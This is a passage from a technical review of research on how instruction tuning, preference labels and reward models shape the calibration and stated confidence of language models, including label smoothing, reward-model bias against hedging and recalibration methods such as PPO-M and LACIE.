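| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.032 | 0.038 |

Tuning without smoothing increased ECE in all six cases, but neither dataset was consistently worse. OpenHermes raised ECE far more than the other dataset on Gemma, slightly less on Mistral, and by almost the same amount on Llama. On MMLU-ProX, a harder test with up to ten options, tuning on either dataset lowered Mistral's ECE from 0.150 to about 0.13. A dataset's effect on calibration therefore cannot be measured on one base model and assumed to hold for another.

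On questions in Yoruba, a language absent from the tuning data, the models' accuracy did not change but their confidence rose. Fine-tuning had evidently made the models more confident in general, including on questions it had not helped them answer. This fits the likelihood argument about easy questions.

Huang and colleagues offer another explanation, citing a theoretical bound that links calibration error on unfamiliar data to how varied the model's internal representations of the prompts are. Earlier work found that fine-tuning can reduce this variety. Zhu's hypothesis instead concerned the variety of the training text. Training on varied text might keep the representations varied, but neither study tests this.

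The last two columns of the table show the effect of label smoothing. In ordinary SFT, the target at each position gives probability 1 to the token in the example and 0 to all others. Label smoothing takes away a share β and spreads it evenly over the *K* tokens in the vocabulary:

$$q'_k=(1-\beta)\,q_k+\frac{\beta}{K}$$

With β = 0.1, the loss on a fully predictable token is lowest when the model gives that token a probability just above 0.9, and it rises as the probability approaches 1.

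Smoothing lowered ECE for every model and dataset on both tests, and it hardly changed accuracy on GlobalMMLU. For Gemma, it also removed the 0.13 gap in ECE between the two datasets. A small change to the loss therefore affected calibration more than the choice between two large instruction sets. However, smoothing discourages certainty about every token equally, without indicating which answers are wrong, so it would make a model underconfident if the model had no tendency toward overconfidence.

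Studies that compare released base and instruction-tuned models can't isolate the data in this way, because only the base model and the test stay the same within each pair. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared pairs from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1 families on three multiple-choice tests. ECE from token probabilities rose in all nine comparisons. The largest rise was from 1.2% to 22.3%, for Mistral on MMLU, and the smallest was from 8.0% to 8.5%, for Llama on ARC-Easy, a science test.

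Stated confidence also rose in all nine comparisons, but its ECE fell in six of them. On ARC-Easy, the Llama base model stated an average confidence of 49% while answering 82% of questions correctly. The instruction-tuned version had the same accuracy but stated 90%. It went from far underconfident to slightly overconfident, and the ECE of its stated confidence fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although the same post-training made the other confidence measure less calibrated.

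Proskurina and colleagues also tested whether more confident models give more uniform explanations, generating five rationales for each selected answer. After instruction tuning, the rationales for a given answer were more similar to each other in all nine comparisons. Variety of wording within the rationales, measured by the share of distinct two-word sequences, rose in some comparisons and fell in others. On CommonsenseQA, the rationales were still more similar after tuning when the researchers cut them to equal length and included only questions where the model chose the same answer before and after tuning. Changes in diversity didn't consistently accompany changes in calibration, so uniform explanations don't reliably indicate that a model has become overconfident.

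### Examples the model already knows

A more controlled approach is to sort the examples by whether the starting model can already answer them. The usual procedure comes from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. They put each question to the model with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples. For each prompt they took one greedy answer, formed from the likeliest token at every step, and 16 random samples. This gives four categories:

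- **HighlyKnown**: all ten greedy answers are right.
- **MaybeKnown**: some greedy answers are right.
- **WeaklyKnown**: no greedy answer is right, but at least one random sample is.
- **Unknown**: none of the 170 answers is right.

They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, on factual questions such as "Where is Benedict located?" They kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the share of Unknown examples. The model learned these examples much more slowly than the others. When training stopped at the best score on held-out questions, after 5 to 10 epochs, the model had learned few of them. Removing them from the training set made almost no difference at that point. After 50 epochs, the model had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen.

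A simple regression describes the effect well, explaining 86% of the variance:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here accuracy is in percent, and *k* and *u* are the shares of the whole training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. If half of the set is known and the model has learned only that half, the predicted accuracy is 40.6%. Once it has learned the unknown half as well, the prediction falls to 36.4%. The model also became worse at recalling facts it had known well. After 50 epochs on Unknown examples alone, it answered only 56% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly, against 98% for a model trained on HighlyKnown examples.

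New facts look harmful in that experiment, but Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about calibration. They used the same sorting procedure, with HighlyKnown examples as known data and Unknown examples as unknown data, and left out the two categories in between. From OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, they built six training sets of equal size, with ratios of unknown to known data from 5:0 to 0:5, and fine-tuned Llama3-8B on each. The model's ECE was lowest with unknown data only and rose as the share of known data grew, both on OpenBookQA and on two other tests. Even the change from 5:0 to 4:1 increased ECE.

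During training on known data, accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising. Average confidence ended above 85% for both right and wrong answers. With unknown data, accuracy and confidence rose together, and confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. At step 600, the AUROC was 0.85 with unknown data and 0.77 with known data. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in expected calibration error (ECE) with three other models, with full fine-tuning as well as LoRA, and on medical questions that they had rewritten to require free-text answers.

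The likelihood argument predicts much of this, because HighlyKnown examples are easy questions and training on them rewards certainty, while training on Unknown examples penalizes it. A model that guessed blindly among four options would almost surely be right at least once in 170 attempts, so a multiple-choice question counts as Unknown only if the model firmly prefers a wrong option. Training on such questions directly penalizes that unwarranted certainty. "New knowledge" is therefore a slightly misleading name for them, although it suits the free-text medical questions better.

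The findings on hallucination and calibration can both hold, because Gekhman and colleagues measured accuracy, not confidence. Their model answered 25.8% of all test questions correctly after 50 epochs on Unknown examples and 40.0% after 50 epochs on HighlyKnown ones. If the first model's average confidence were 30% and the second's 70%, the first would hallucinate more but be far better calibrated. Nobody has reported the models' actual confidence, so this example shows only that the two results are compatible.

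The studies found different effects on accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy rose when they deleted known examples, whereas for PaLM 2-S a larger share of unknown examples always lowered it. The type of question probably explains the difference. Learning where one town is doesn't help a model locate another, but a hard science question can teach it a principle or a way of reading questions that helps with the next one. The length of training also matters, because unknown examples lowered PaLM 2-S's accuracy mainly after the point where a developer would normally stop.

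New facts could also cause overconfidence in another way. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which models that had learned new facts gave the new answers much higher probabilities, even in irrelevant contexts. A model that does this will sometimes be confidently wrong. To find out which effect is stronger, a researcher would have to track accuracy and confidence in the same runs, from the first epoch to full memorization, and include the MaybeKnown examples. Training on those examples alone gave PaLM 2-S its best overall accuracy, and they are the most likely to teach a model intermediate confidence.

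Deleting the known examples is not a reliable remedy. Removing a quarter of them improved calibration on ARC-Challenge and worsened it on OpenBookQA. Wang and colleagues instead propose CogCalib, which keeps all the examples and treats known and unknown ones differently during training:

1. The model trains briefly on the new data to pick up its format, so that an unfamiliar style doesn't look like missing knowledge.
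2. For each example, the method computes −log *p* of the correct answer and treats the example as known if the value is below a threshold.
3. Known examples get an extra loss term that discourages high confidence, such as label smoothing. Unknown examples get the ordinary loss.
4. The method resets the threshold regularly, using a small set of examples on which it can check whether the model answers correctly.

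With label smoothing as the extra term, CogCalib cut Llama3-8B's average ECE on five tasks from 14.5% to 4.5% and slightly raised accuracy. Temperature scaling reduced ECE only to 11.4%. Applying the extra term to every example, or to a random selection of the same size, gave worse accuracy and calibration, which supports the idea that the excess confidence comes from known examples. CogCalib also improved calibration on subjects outside the training data. For example, ECE on psychology questions fell from 23.4% to 14.8%. The evidence for other models is weaker than it appears, because the out-of-domain figures for Mistral-7B are identical to those for Llama2-13B, presumably through a copying error.

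Developers had already instruction-tuned all of these models, and the new training sets were narrow. The results therefore concern further tuning of an assistant and may not carry over to the broad SFT mixes that turn a base model into an assistant. If they do, a stronger base model will already know more of any given mix, so the same data will make it more overconfident. This would be another reason a dataset's effect depends on the model trained on it.

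### Reasoning traces and confidence fidelity

Many recent SFT sets consist of long reasoning traces, as in OLMo 3 Think. These traces contain many phrases like "wait" and "let me check", so a model that imitates them might express its doubts more faithfully. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct each with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on SYNTHETIC-1, a set of about two million mathematics and science traces from DeepSeek-R1.

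They scored every step of a response separately. A language model rated how decisive the wording was, and a formula combining the responding model's token probabilities and hidden states estimated its internal confidence. Fidelity is again 1 minus the absolute difference between the two scores, averaged over steps and then over the range of confidence the responding model shows. The table gives fidelity on AIME (competition mathematics problems) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) before and after SFT.

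| Starting model and test | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AIME | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.82 → 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SuperGPQA | 0.80 → 0.46 | 0.84 → 0.89 | 0.82 → 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME | 0.97 → 0.75 | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.91 → 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SuperGPQA | 0.96 → 0.58 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.64 |

The models learned to sound hesitant while their internal confidence stayed almost the same. This lowered fidelity because the models expressed too little confidence, which is unusual. A second estimate of internal confidence, from token probabilities alone, gave similar results. It rose for Llama and fell by about 0.09 for Qwen, but Qwen's decisiveness fell by far more, and fidelity dropped in all four cases. This is good evidence that SFT can teach models to express doubt as a matter of style, as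 the likelihood argument suggests.

Because each pair shares a starting model, this is a better experiment than a comparison of released families. But it has no control in which the same models were trained on an equal number of DeepSeek-R1 answers without the reasoning, so the effect of long traces is hard to separate from the effect of further SFT in general. The traces also made responses seven to eleven times as long, and the scores average over all the steps, so they don't show whether the final answer, often all that a user reads, also became more hesitant.

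Another comparison in the same study had the opposite result. Gani and colleagues compared two post-trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B base model, one that DeepSeek trained on its own model's reasoning traces and one that Alibaba trained for reasoning. DeepSeek's version was more decisive and had lower token-probability confidence, which brought its decisiveness and confidence closer together. Its fidelity on a set of very hard expert questions was 0.79, against 0.55 for Alibaba's version. Whether reasoning traces raise or lower fidelity thus depends on the comparison model, whose training data in this case are secret.

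The fidelity figures also depend on how the researchers estimate internal confidence. Across traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with confidence from token probabilities but only 0.10 with confidence from repeated sampling. The sampling estimate is closest to the measure Liu and colleagues used in *MetaFaith*, but the comparison before and after SFT on SYNTHETIC-1 doesn't include it.

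### Examples that teach confidence directly

If models learn expressions of doubt from example answers, developers could write examples in which the stated confidence matches how often such answers are correct. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They sampled several answers to each training question, took the most common one, and calculated the share of samples that agreed with it. They then looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were correct. If answers with 90% agreement are correct 70% of the time, the training example pairs the most common answer with a stated confidence of 0.70, plus a little random noise to discourage the model from repeating a few round numbers.

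On new questions from the same sets, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.05 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 0.75 to 0.04 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on MMLU-Pro and from 0.53 to 0.76 on GSM8K. Accuracy didn't change significantly, as expected when the model trains on its own most common answers.

In the same study, Steyvers and colleagues ran the cleanest data experiment described here. They retrained GPT-4.1-mini on the same questions, with answers chosen the same way, but used the raw agreement as the label, 0.90 instead of 0.70 in the example above. ECE was then 0.31 instead of 0.05 on MMLU-Pro, and 0.37 instead of 0.04 on GSM8K. AUROC was about the same with either kind of label. The label values thus determined the overall level of stated confidence, while the model's ability to rank its answers came from the agreement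 between samples. Raw agreement is the right label for a developer who wants confidence fidelity, so fidelity and calibration require different training data here.

The training carried over only partly to new subjects. After training on all three source sets together, GPT-4.1-mini gave the following results.

| Test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
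| LegalBench (law) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The model ranked its answers better on all three benchmarks, but its calibration got worse on TruthfulQA. Agreement may not be related to accuracy on questions about common misconceptions the way it is on trivia and exam questions.

Transfer to another kind of request was harder still. Steyvers and colleagues trained separate models to say which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. This did not improve the numerical confidence that the models stated for single answers, and training on single answers did not improve the comparisons. Training on both lowered ECE on the medical and legal tests to 0.15 for GPT-4.1-mini. For the Llama model, joint training also helped with single answers but made the comparisons slightly worse than training on comparisons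 alone. Adding such examples to a general SFT mix should therefore help mostly on requests that resemble them.

### Differences between epochs and seeds

Calibration also changes from run to run, which complicates all of these comparisons. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) gives a sense of how much. The study fine-tuned six models on translation, reading comprehension and mathematics, and computed 12 confidence scores for each model and task, for a total of 216 combinations. It averaged each result over three random seeds. It used the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which, like AUROC, measures how well confidence ranks answers and ignores the level of confidence. PRR is 1 if discarding the least confident answers first works as well as discarding the worst answers first, and 0 if it works no better than discarding answers at random.

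PRR got worse after fine-tuning in 112 combinations and better in 104. This nearly even split is partly an artifact of how PRR was calculated. Some of the scores, such as average token probability, go up when a model is more confident, and others, such as entropy, go down, but the calculation treats them all alike. For the BART model on reading comprehension, PRR rose by 0.626 with token probability and fell by 0.638 with token entropy, although both describe the same change. With average token probability alone, the ranking improved in 13 of 18 cases, and four of the five declines were in mathematics. The results therefore only weakly support the claim that fine-tuning is as likely to harm the ranking as to help it.

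The evidence on variability doesn't depend on these signs. PRR fell by as much as 0.290 from one epoch to the next, and the score that ranked answers best after the first epochs was not always the best later. Changing the number of training examples between 100 and 2,000 made a significant difference in 31 of the 216 combinations, and still did so in 13 when the number of training steps was the same. For Llama 3.1-8B on translation, the average gain with token probability was 0.092, but the standard deviation across seeds was 0.107. With that much noise, two runs on identical data would typically differ by about 0.15.

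These figures concern ranking, and there is less evidence on how much ECE varies. Wang and colleagues report the standard deviation of average confidence over three seeds, separately for right and wrong answers. It was between 0.7 and 1.8 percentage points at step 600, and as high as 6.7 points at step 100. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level and its accuracy stays the same, a change in average confidence changes ECE by the same amount. With a standard deviation of 1.8 points, two runs on identical data would typically differ by about 2.5 points of ECE, even late in training.

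By this rough standard, the 13-point gap between OpenHermes and the Tülu 3 mixture on Gemma is probably a real difference between the runs, though the learning rate may account for some of it. The gaps of 1.3 points on Mistral and 0.2 points on Llama are too small to rank the datasets. The four Tülu 3 variants that the Allen Institute trained without one part of the SFT data are each a single run, so a difference of a point or two in ECE between them could come from the seed alone. To attribute a difference that small to the missing data, researchers would have to repeat the training with several seeds and compare the models at more than one point in training.

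## What preference data and reward models favour

Preference data could teach a model to sound sure if raters pick the more assured of two answers. A reward model would then learn to give assured wording a high score, and training would move the assistant toward that wording. This would raise stated confidence in particular. But token probabilities can become overconfident through preference collapse, even without any bias against doubt.

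What raters favour and what reward models favour need separate evidence. Raters may reject hedged answers only because those answers are more often wrong, and a reward model may turn a slight preference among raters into a strong one.

### Doubt in human preference labels

The best-known audit is *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024). It examines the four preference datasets used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project: OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, OpenAI's summarization feedback, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise. Each pair in these datasets has one chosen and one rejected answer. The paper counts the answers that contain words of certainty ("I'm certain") or doubt ("I'm not sure").

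| Wording | Share of chosen answers | Share of rejected answers | How often such an answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% | 48.0% |
| Doubt | 4.47% | 5.02% | 47.1% |

Both differences are statistically significant but small. In pairwise comparisons, raters preferred plain answers to emphatic and doubtful ones by 9% each, and emphatic answers to doubtful ones by 8%. They were therefore biased against doubt but not in favor of emphatic certainty.

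But people read plain statements as confident, so a preference for plain answers still rewards sounding sure. In the same study, 25 participants saw difficult questions about capital cities and the opening words of an AI's reply, and decided whether to rely on it. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on "I'm certain it's", and on openings that expressed doubt only about 10% of the time.

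The audit is now mainly of historical interest because the answers it examined come from models of roughly the GPT-3 generation. One of the four datasets is synthetic, as its name indicates, so its labels may not reflect human preferences at all.

A bigger problem is that the audit didn't check which answers were correct. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested more recent models and found that hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. At those rates, if errors were independent, a rater with no dislike of hedging who chose the correct answer when only one was correct, and otherwise tossed a coin, would prefer the hedged answer just 38% of the time. That is a larger disadvantage than Zhou and colleagues observed, so their result doesn't establish that raters penalized hedging itself.

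A newer audit doesn't start from a list of words. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, converted the two answers in each pair to numerical vectors and trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks data into a few recognizable features, on the difference between them. A language model described each feature in words. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant. These are the features closest to confidence in six of the seven datasets:

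| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14% |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8% |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the user's circumstances | +1% |
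| Tülu 3 mixture | Talks about being an AI and its abilities or limits | −20% |

Most of the features with a large penalty combine doubt with a failure to answer. "I think it's Canberra" expresses doubt but still answers the question, and these results don't show how raters treat answers like that. Where the qualification is part of a useful answer, as in Community Alignment, the effect nearly disappears. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of what people reward in AI responses, likewise estimated that caution markers had an average effect close to zero (0.05, against 0.65 for markers of a viewpoint). PRISM's raters also marked answers down by 8% for asserting definitive opinions.

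There is therefore fairly good evidence that people dislike evasive answers, but only weak evidence that they dislike a short, honest hedge. However, Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on HH-RLHF may learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty, when the raters only wanted a helpful answer where one was possible.

### Labels from language models

Human taste matters less for the models whose data are public, because language models produced most of the labels in the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 preference data. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests how language models acting as judges react to hedging. In its benchmark, five models graded answers against a reference answer. People had marked the answers as right or wrong before words of certainty or doubt were added, and the additions didn't change the content.

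All five model judges, including GPT-4o, were sensitive to the wording, and most were biased against expressions of doubt. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of correct GPT-4 answers in their neutral form but only 47.8% when they contained doubt, even though it was given the reference answer. Llama-3-70B's acceptance rate fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%. Human judges in the study judged the answers by correctness and ignored the added words. When the researchers added doubt to a stronger model's outputs, the model judges switched their preference to a weaker model's output in more than 30% of cases.

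This makes it plausible that GPT-4o's labels for Tülu 3 are biased, although the honesty rubric it followed deducts only one point when a correct answer is unconfident.

A direct audit of the labels for hedging would settle the question, but nobody appears to have published one. Movva and colleagues analyzed the Tülu 3 mixture, but none of the 19 features they could reliably describe concerns hedging. They had also removed questions with objectively correct answers, which matter most for calibration. There also seems to be no audit of hedging in the OLMo mixtures, including the OLMo 3 Think pairs that no judge labeled.

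Whether training on preference labels makes the open-data models sound sure is therefore untested, but the data are available for anyone to check. An audit could take questions with known answers and compare how often hedged answers are preferred to plain ones, both when the two answers are right and when the two are wrong.

### What reward models score highly

Zhou and colleagues also tested the reward model that OpenAssistant had trained on the four datasets. They had it score replies to "What is the capital of X?" built from 30 common phrasings. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86.

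These gaps are far larger than the labels seem to justify. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 5.89 between plain and doubtful wording means the plain reply should win 99.7% of the time. Even if we read the 9% advantage in the data as a 59–41 split, the gap would be only 0.36. The reward model may have exaggerated a weak pattern, or associated doubtful phrases with evasive answers, which raters dislike more. The test replies were also much shorter and more uniform than most of the reward model's training data, so the scores may not apply to ordinary answers.

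Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested numerical confidence instead. They took about 3,000 answer pairs from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and appended a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer. High confidence scores were random integers from 7 to 10, and low ones were from 0 to 3. They compared two copies of the same answer that differed only in this number. The table's first model, ArmoRM, is a standard reward model. The second, Tülu 2 DPO 7B, is a predecessor of Tülu 3. A DPO model can act as a reward model because the change in an answer's probability during DPO implies a score.

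| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tülu 2 DPO 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer beats rejected answer, no confidence given | 92% | 75% |
| High confidence beats low on the same chosen answer | 97% | 60% |
| High confidence beats low on the same rejected answer | 87% | 59% |
| Chosen answer with low confidence beats rejected answer with high | 41% | 64% |

ArmoRM had a strong bias toward high confidence scores. It usually preferred the better answer, but swapping the confidence scores made it prefer the worse one in most pairs. Tülu 2 DPO had a milder bias, but it rewarded confidence almost equally on good and bad answers. Rejected answers aren't always wrong, so these results are better evidence that the models reward confidence regardless of which answer was preferred than regardless of which was correct.

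*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested how five reward models score right and wrong answers to knowledge and reasoning questions, stated either plainly or after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Three of the models were from the Skywork family, one was from the Allen Institute for AI, and one was the older OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used. A good reward model should rank a plain right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer.

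All five reward models significantly preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over an incorrect one by 22.6% on average. The bias against hedging therefore persisted in reward models near the top of their leaderboard, although the test used only one hedging phrase.

Part of this bias has a simple internal form. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activity over hedged answers, subtracted the average over plain ones, and scaled the difference to a unit vector **p**. They then removed that direction from the activity **h** before the model computed its score:

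$$\mathbf h_{\text{new}}=\mathbf h-\alpha(\mathbf p^{\top}\mathbf h)\,\mathbf p$$

With α = 1, every model penalized hedging less. A model still scored the direct wording higher when it had ranked the plain answers correctly, but it now scored the hedged wording higher when it had ranked them wrongly. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test, stayed at 70.1%. The researchers did not train an assistant with the corrected scores, so their effect on a finished model's calibration is unknown.

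*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* contains a similar finding on a smaller scale. Removing an "I don't know" feature from one preference model raised the reward for an answer from 4.79 to 6.02. This answer was among the examples the feature affected most, so a typical change would be smaller.

### One preference pair from label to update

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" Answer A is "I'm not sure, but I think it's Canberra." Answer B is "It's Sydney."

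**Labeling.** Raters who know the capital should choose A. Those who don't can judge only by the wording. Suppose they chose B, the plain answer, nine times in ten, which is roughly how often people in the user study relied on plain answers. A would then win a majority only if more than 44% of raters knew the capital. Under Tülu 3's honesty rubric, GPT-4o should give A 4 points and B 1. If it mistook Sydney for the capital, it should give A 2 and B 5.

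Suppose the label correctly favors A, which is right but hedged, over B, which is wrong but unhedged. The reward model also learns from thousands of other pairs, and the hedged answer may have lost in many of them. The model could then add 2 points for a correct answer and subtract 3 for a hedge. "It's Canberra" would score 2, B would score 0 and A would score −1, so B would beat A even though the label for this pair favored A.

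In RLHF with β = 0.1, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{-1/0.1}$, or about 1 in 22,000, and favors "It's Canberra" even more strongly over both. If the model usually recalls the right city, it will tend to drop the hedge and keep the answer. If it is unsure, a plain guess still scores 3 points more than the same guess with a hedge. Training on this reward therefore pushes the model to state its most likely answer plainly, however uncertain it is.

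DPO uses the label directly, so it raises the probability of A, including the words "I'm not sure", relative to B. By itself, this pair would encourage hedging, and with the opposite label it would discourage both the hedge and the correct city. The answers differ in both correctness and confidence, so this pair alone can't separate the effects of the two. Separating them requires pairs that give the same answer with different levels of confidence.

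### Recalibrated rewards

Leng and colleagues built pairs of that kind. They attached a high and a low confidence score to both answers in each preference pair, and trained the reward model further with this loss:

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\bigr)$$

Here *R* is the reward, $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected answers, and *h* and *l* are high and low confidence. The loss favours high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. It needs no answer key, but it relies on chosen answers being correct, so the researchers used only pairs with a clear difference in quality. After this training, a Llama 3 8B reward model gave high confidence the higher reward on 38% of rejected answers, down from 94%. Its ability to pick the better answer when no confidence score was included hardly changed.

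They call reinforcement learning with this reward model PPO-M, after proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm commonly used in RLHF. A second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, scores what remains as $\hat r$, and compares that with a running average $\bar r$ of earlier scores:

$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

where *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\bar r=1$, an answer scoring 3 earns 4.6 at 90% confidence and 1.8 at 20%. An answer scoring 0 earns −0.8 and 0.6 respectively. The reward is linear in *s*, so a model that maximized it perfectly would state 0% or 100% every time, whichever side of the average it expected to land on. Any calibration at intermediate levels has to come from imperfect optimization.

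Leng and colleagues applied both methods to SFT versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For comparison, they ran plain PPO, and PPO with a request for a confidence score added to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. The table gives ECE for stated confidence, averaged over six tests of mathematics, science, common sense, misconceptions, counting and professional knowledge.

| Model and answer style | SFT | Plain PPO | PPO with confidence requests | PPO-M | PPO-C |
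|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, direct | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B, direct | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Mistral 7B, reasoning | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

In the paper's own results, plain PPO had lower ECE than SFT in 13 of 24 comparisons, although the paper describes plain PPO as harming calibration. Rising accuracy explains some of this. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K with reasoning rose from 55% to 74%, which brought it closer to a high stated confidence. Plain PPO training also included no requests for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias toward high scores had little effect. PPO with confidence requests added had higher ECE than SFT in 15 of the 24 comparisons.

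The most informative contrast is between PPO with confidence requests and PPO-M, which used the same prompts and differed only in the reward model. ECE was lower with PPO-M's recalibrated reward model in all 24 comparisons. These comparisons aren't independent, because they come from just two pairs of trained models, but they are good evidence that a reward model's bias affects the confidence an assistant states. Recalibration mostly improved the overall level of confidence. AUROC for the PPO-M models ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, so their stated confidence was still a poor guide to which answers were right.

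The same extra pairs also work with DPO. Leng and colleagues started from a Mistral 7B model that had already gone through DPO and added the two confidence comparisons to the DPO loss. With reasoning, average ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.18 and average AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.66. A control run using ordinary DPO on the same chosen and rejected answers, without the confidence terms, lowered ECE to 0.24, so more preference training doesn't always make stated confidence worse. The confidence terms accounted for the remaining improvement of roughly 0.06.

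### Preference pairs from a listener's decisions

A number appended to an answer is easy to manipulate, but users also judge confidence from tone and detail. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, built preference pairs that cover these cues too:

1. A Mistral 7B base model, the "speaker", wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions, with instructions to express its confidence.
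2. The researchers removed the answer itself from each response, so that only the surrounding wording was left.
3. A second copy of Mistral 7B, the "listener", read this wording and gave a probability of accepting the answer. A response counted as accepted if the probability was above the median, 0.66.
4. The researchers compared the decision with the answer key. Accepted right answers and rejected wrong answers ranked equally at the top, then rejected right answers, and accepted wrong answers came last.

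In the Canberra example, the listener would probably reject A and accept B. LACIE would still rank A above B, because it ranks an unconvincing right answer above a convincing wrong one. It also ranks an unconvincing wrong answer above a convincing wrong one, which directly rewards the model for sounding unsure when it is likely to be wrong.

This produced about 14,000 pairs for DPO. The next table gives results for three base models on 1,000 new questions. Confidence here is the listener's probability of accepting the answer, and ECE excludes questions the model didn't answer.

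| Base model | AUROC | ECE | No answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.15 → 0.12 | 1% → 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 → 0.72 | 0.19 → 0.12 | 13% → 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 → 0.80 | 0.27 → 0.14 | 13% → 33% |

After training, the models' wording separated right answers from wrong ones much better than before, when it had carried almost no information about correctness. As a control, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained the same models on pairs in which the right answer was always preferred to the wrong one, regardless of the listener's decisions. AUROC then reached only 0.58 to 0.65, and average ECE did not improve. The listener's decisions were therefore important for the base models, but they mattered less for the chat version of Llama 3 8B, where the control did about as well as LACIE (an ECE of 0.11, against 0.12 for LACIE).

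Because the same listener model made the training pairs and scored the test, the speaker could have learned cues that only this listener responds to. To check for this, the study had five human annotators decide whether to accept answers that Mistral 7B gave before and after training. Excluding questions whose answers the annotators already knew left just under 80 answers from each version. The annotators accepted 17 wrong answers from the trained model, compared with 32 from the original, a 47% reduction. The number of right answers they accepted barely changed, falling from 31 to 30.

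The cues carried over to people, at least in this small sample. Some of the reduction probably came from more frequent "I don't know" responses, even though none of the training pairs contained one. On TruthfulQA, which was not used in training, the share of truthful answers rose from 27% to 55%, while the share of informative ones fell from 99% to 90%.

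## Experiments that change the training objective

Two model families trained on the same questions could still differ in calibration if their training objectives differed. SFT trains a model to match the frequencies in its examples, DPO trains it to favor one answer over another, and RLVR rewards it for correct answers. If the choice of objective affects confidence strongly enough, it could explain the calibration gap between two families, and swapping their datasets would not close that gap.

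To test how the training objective affects calibration, researchers train one starting model on the same questions under several objectives. They can keep at most the questions and correct answers the same, because each objective uses different data. SFT trains on example answers, DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and RLVR on the model's own attempts, checked against an answer key. The comparison of Mistral-7B's SFT and DPO versions did not keep both the questions and the correct answers the same.

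### SFT, GRPO and DPO on shared questions

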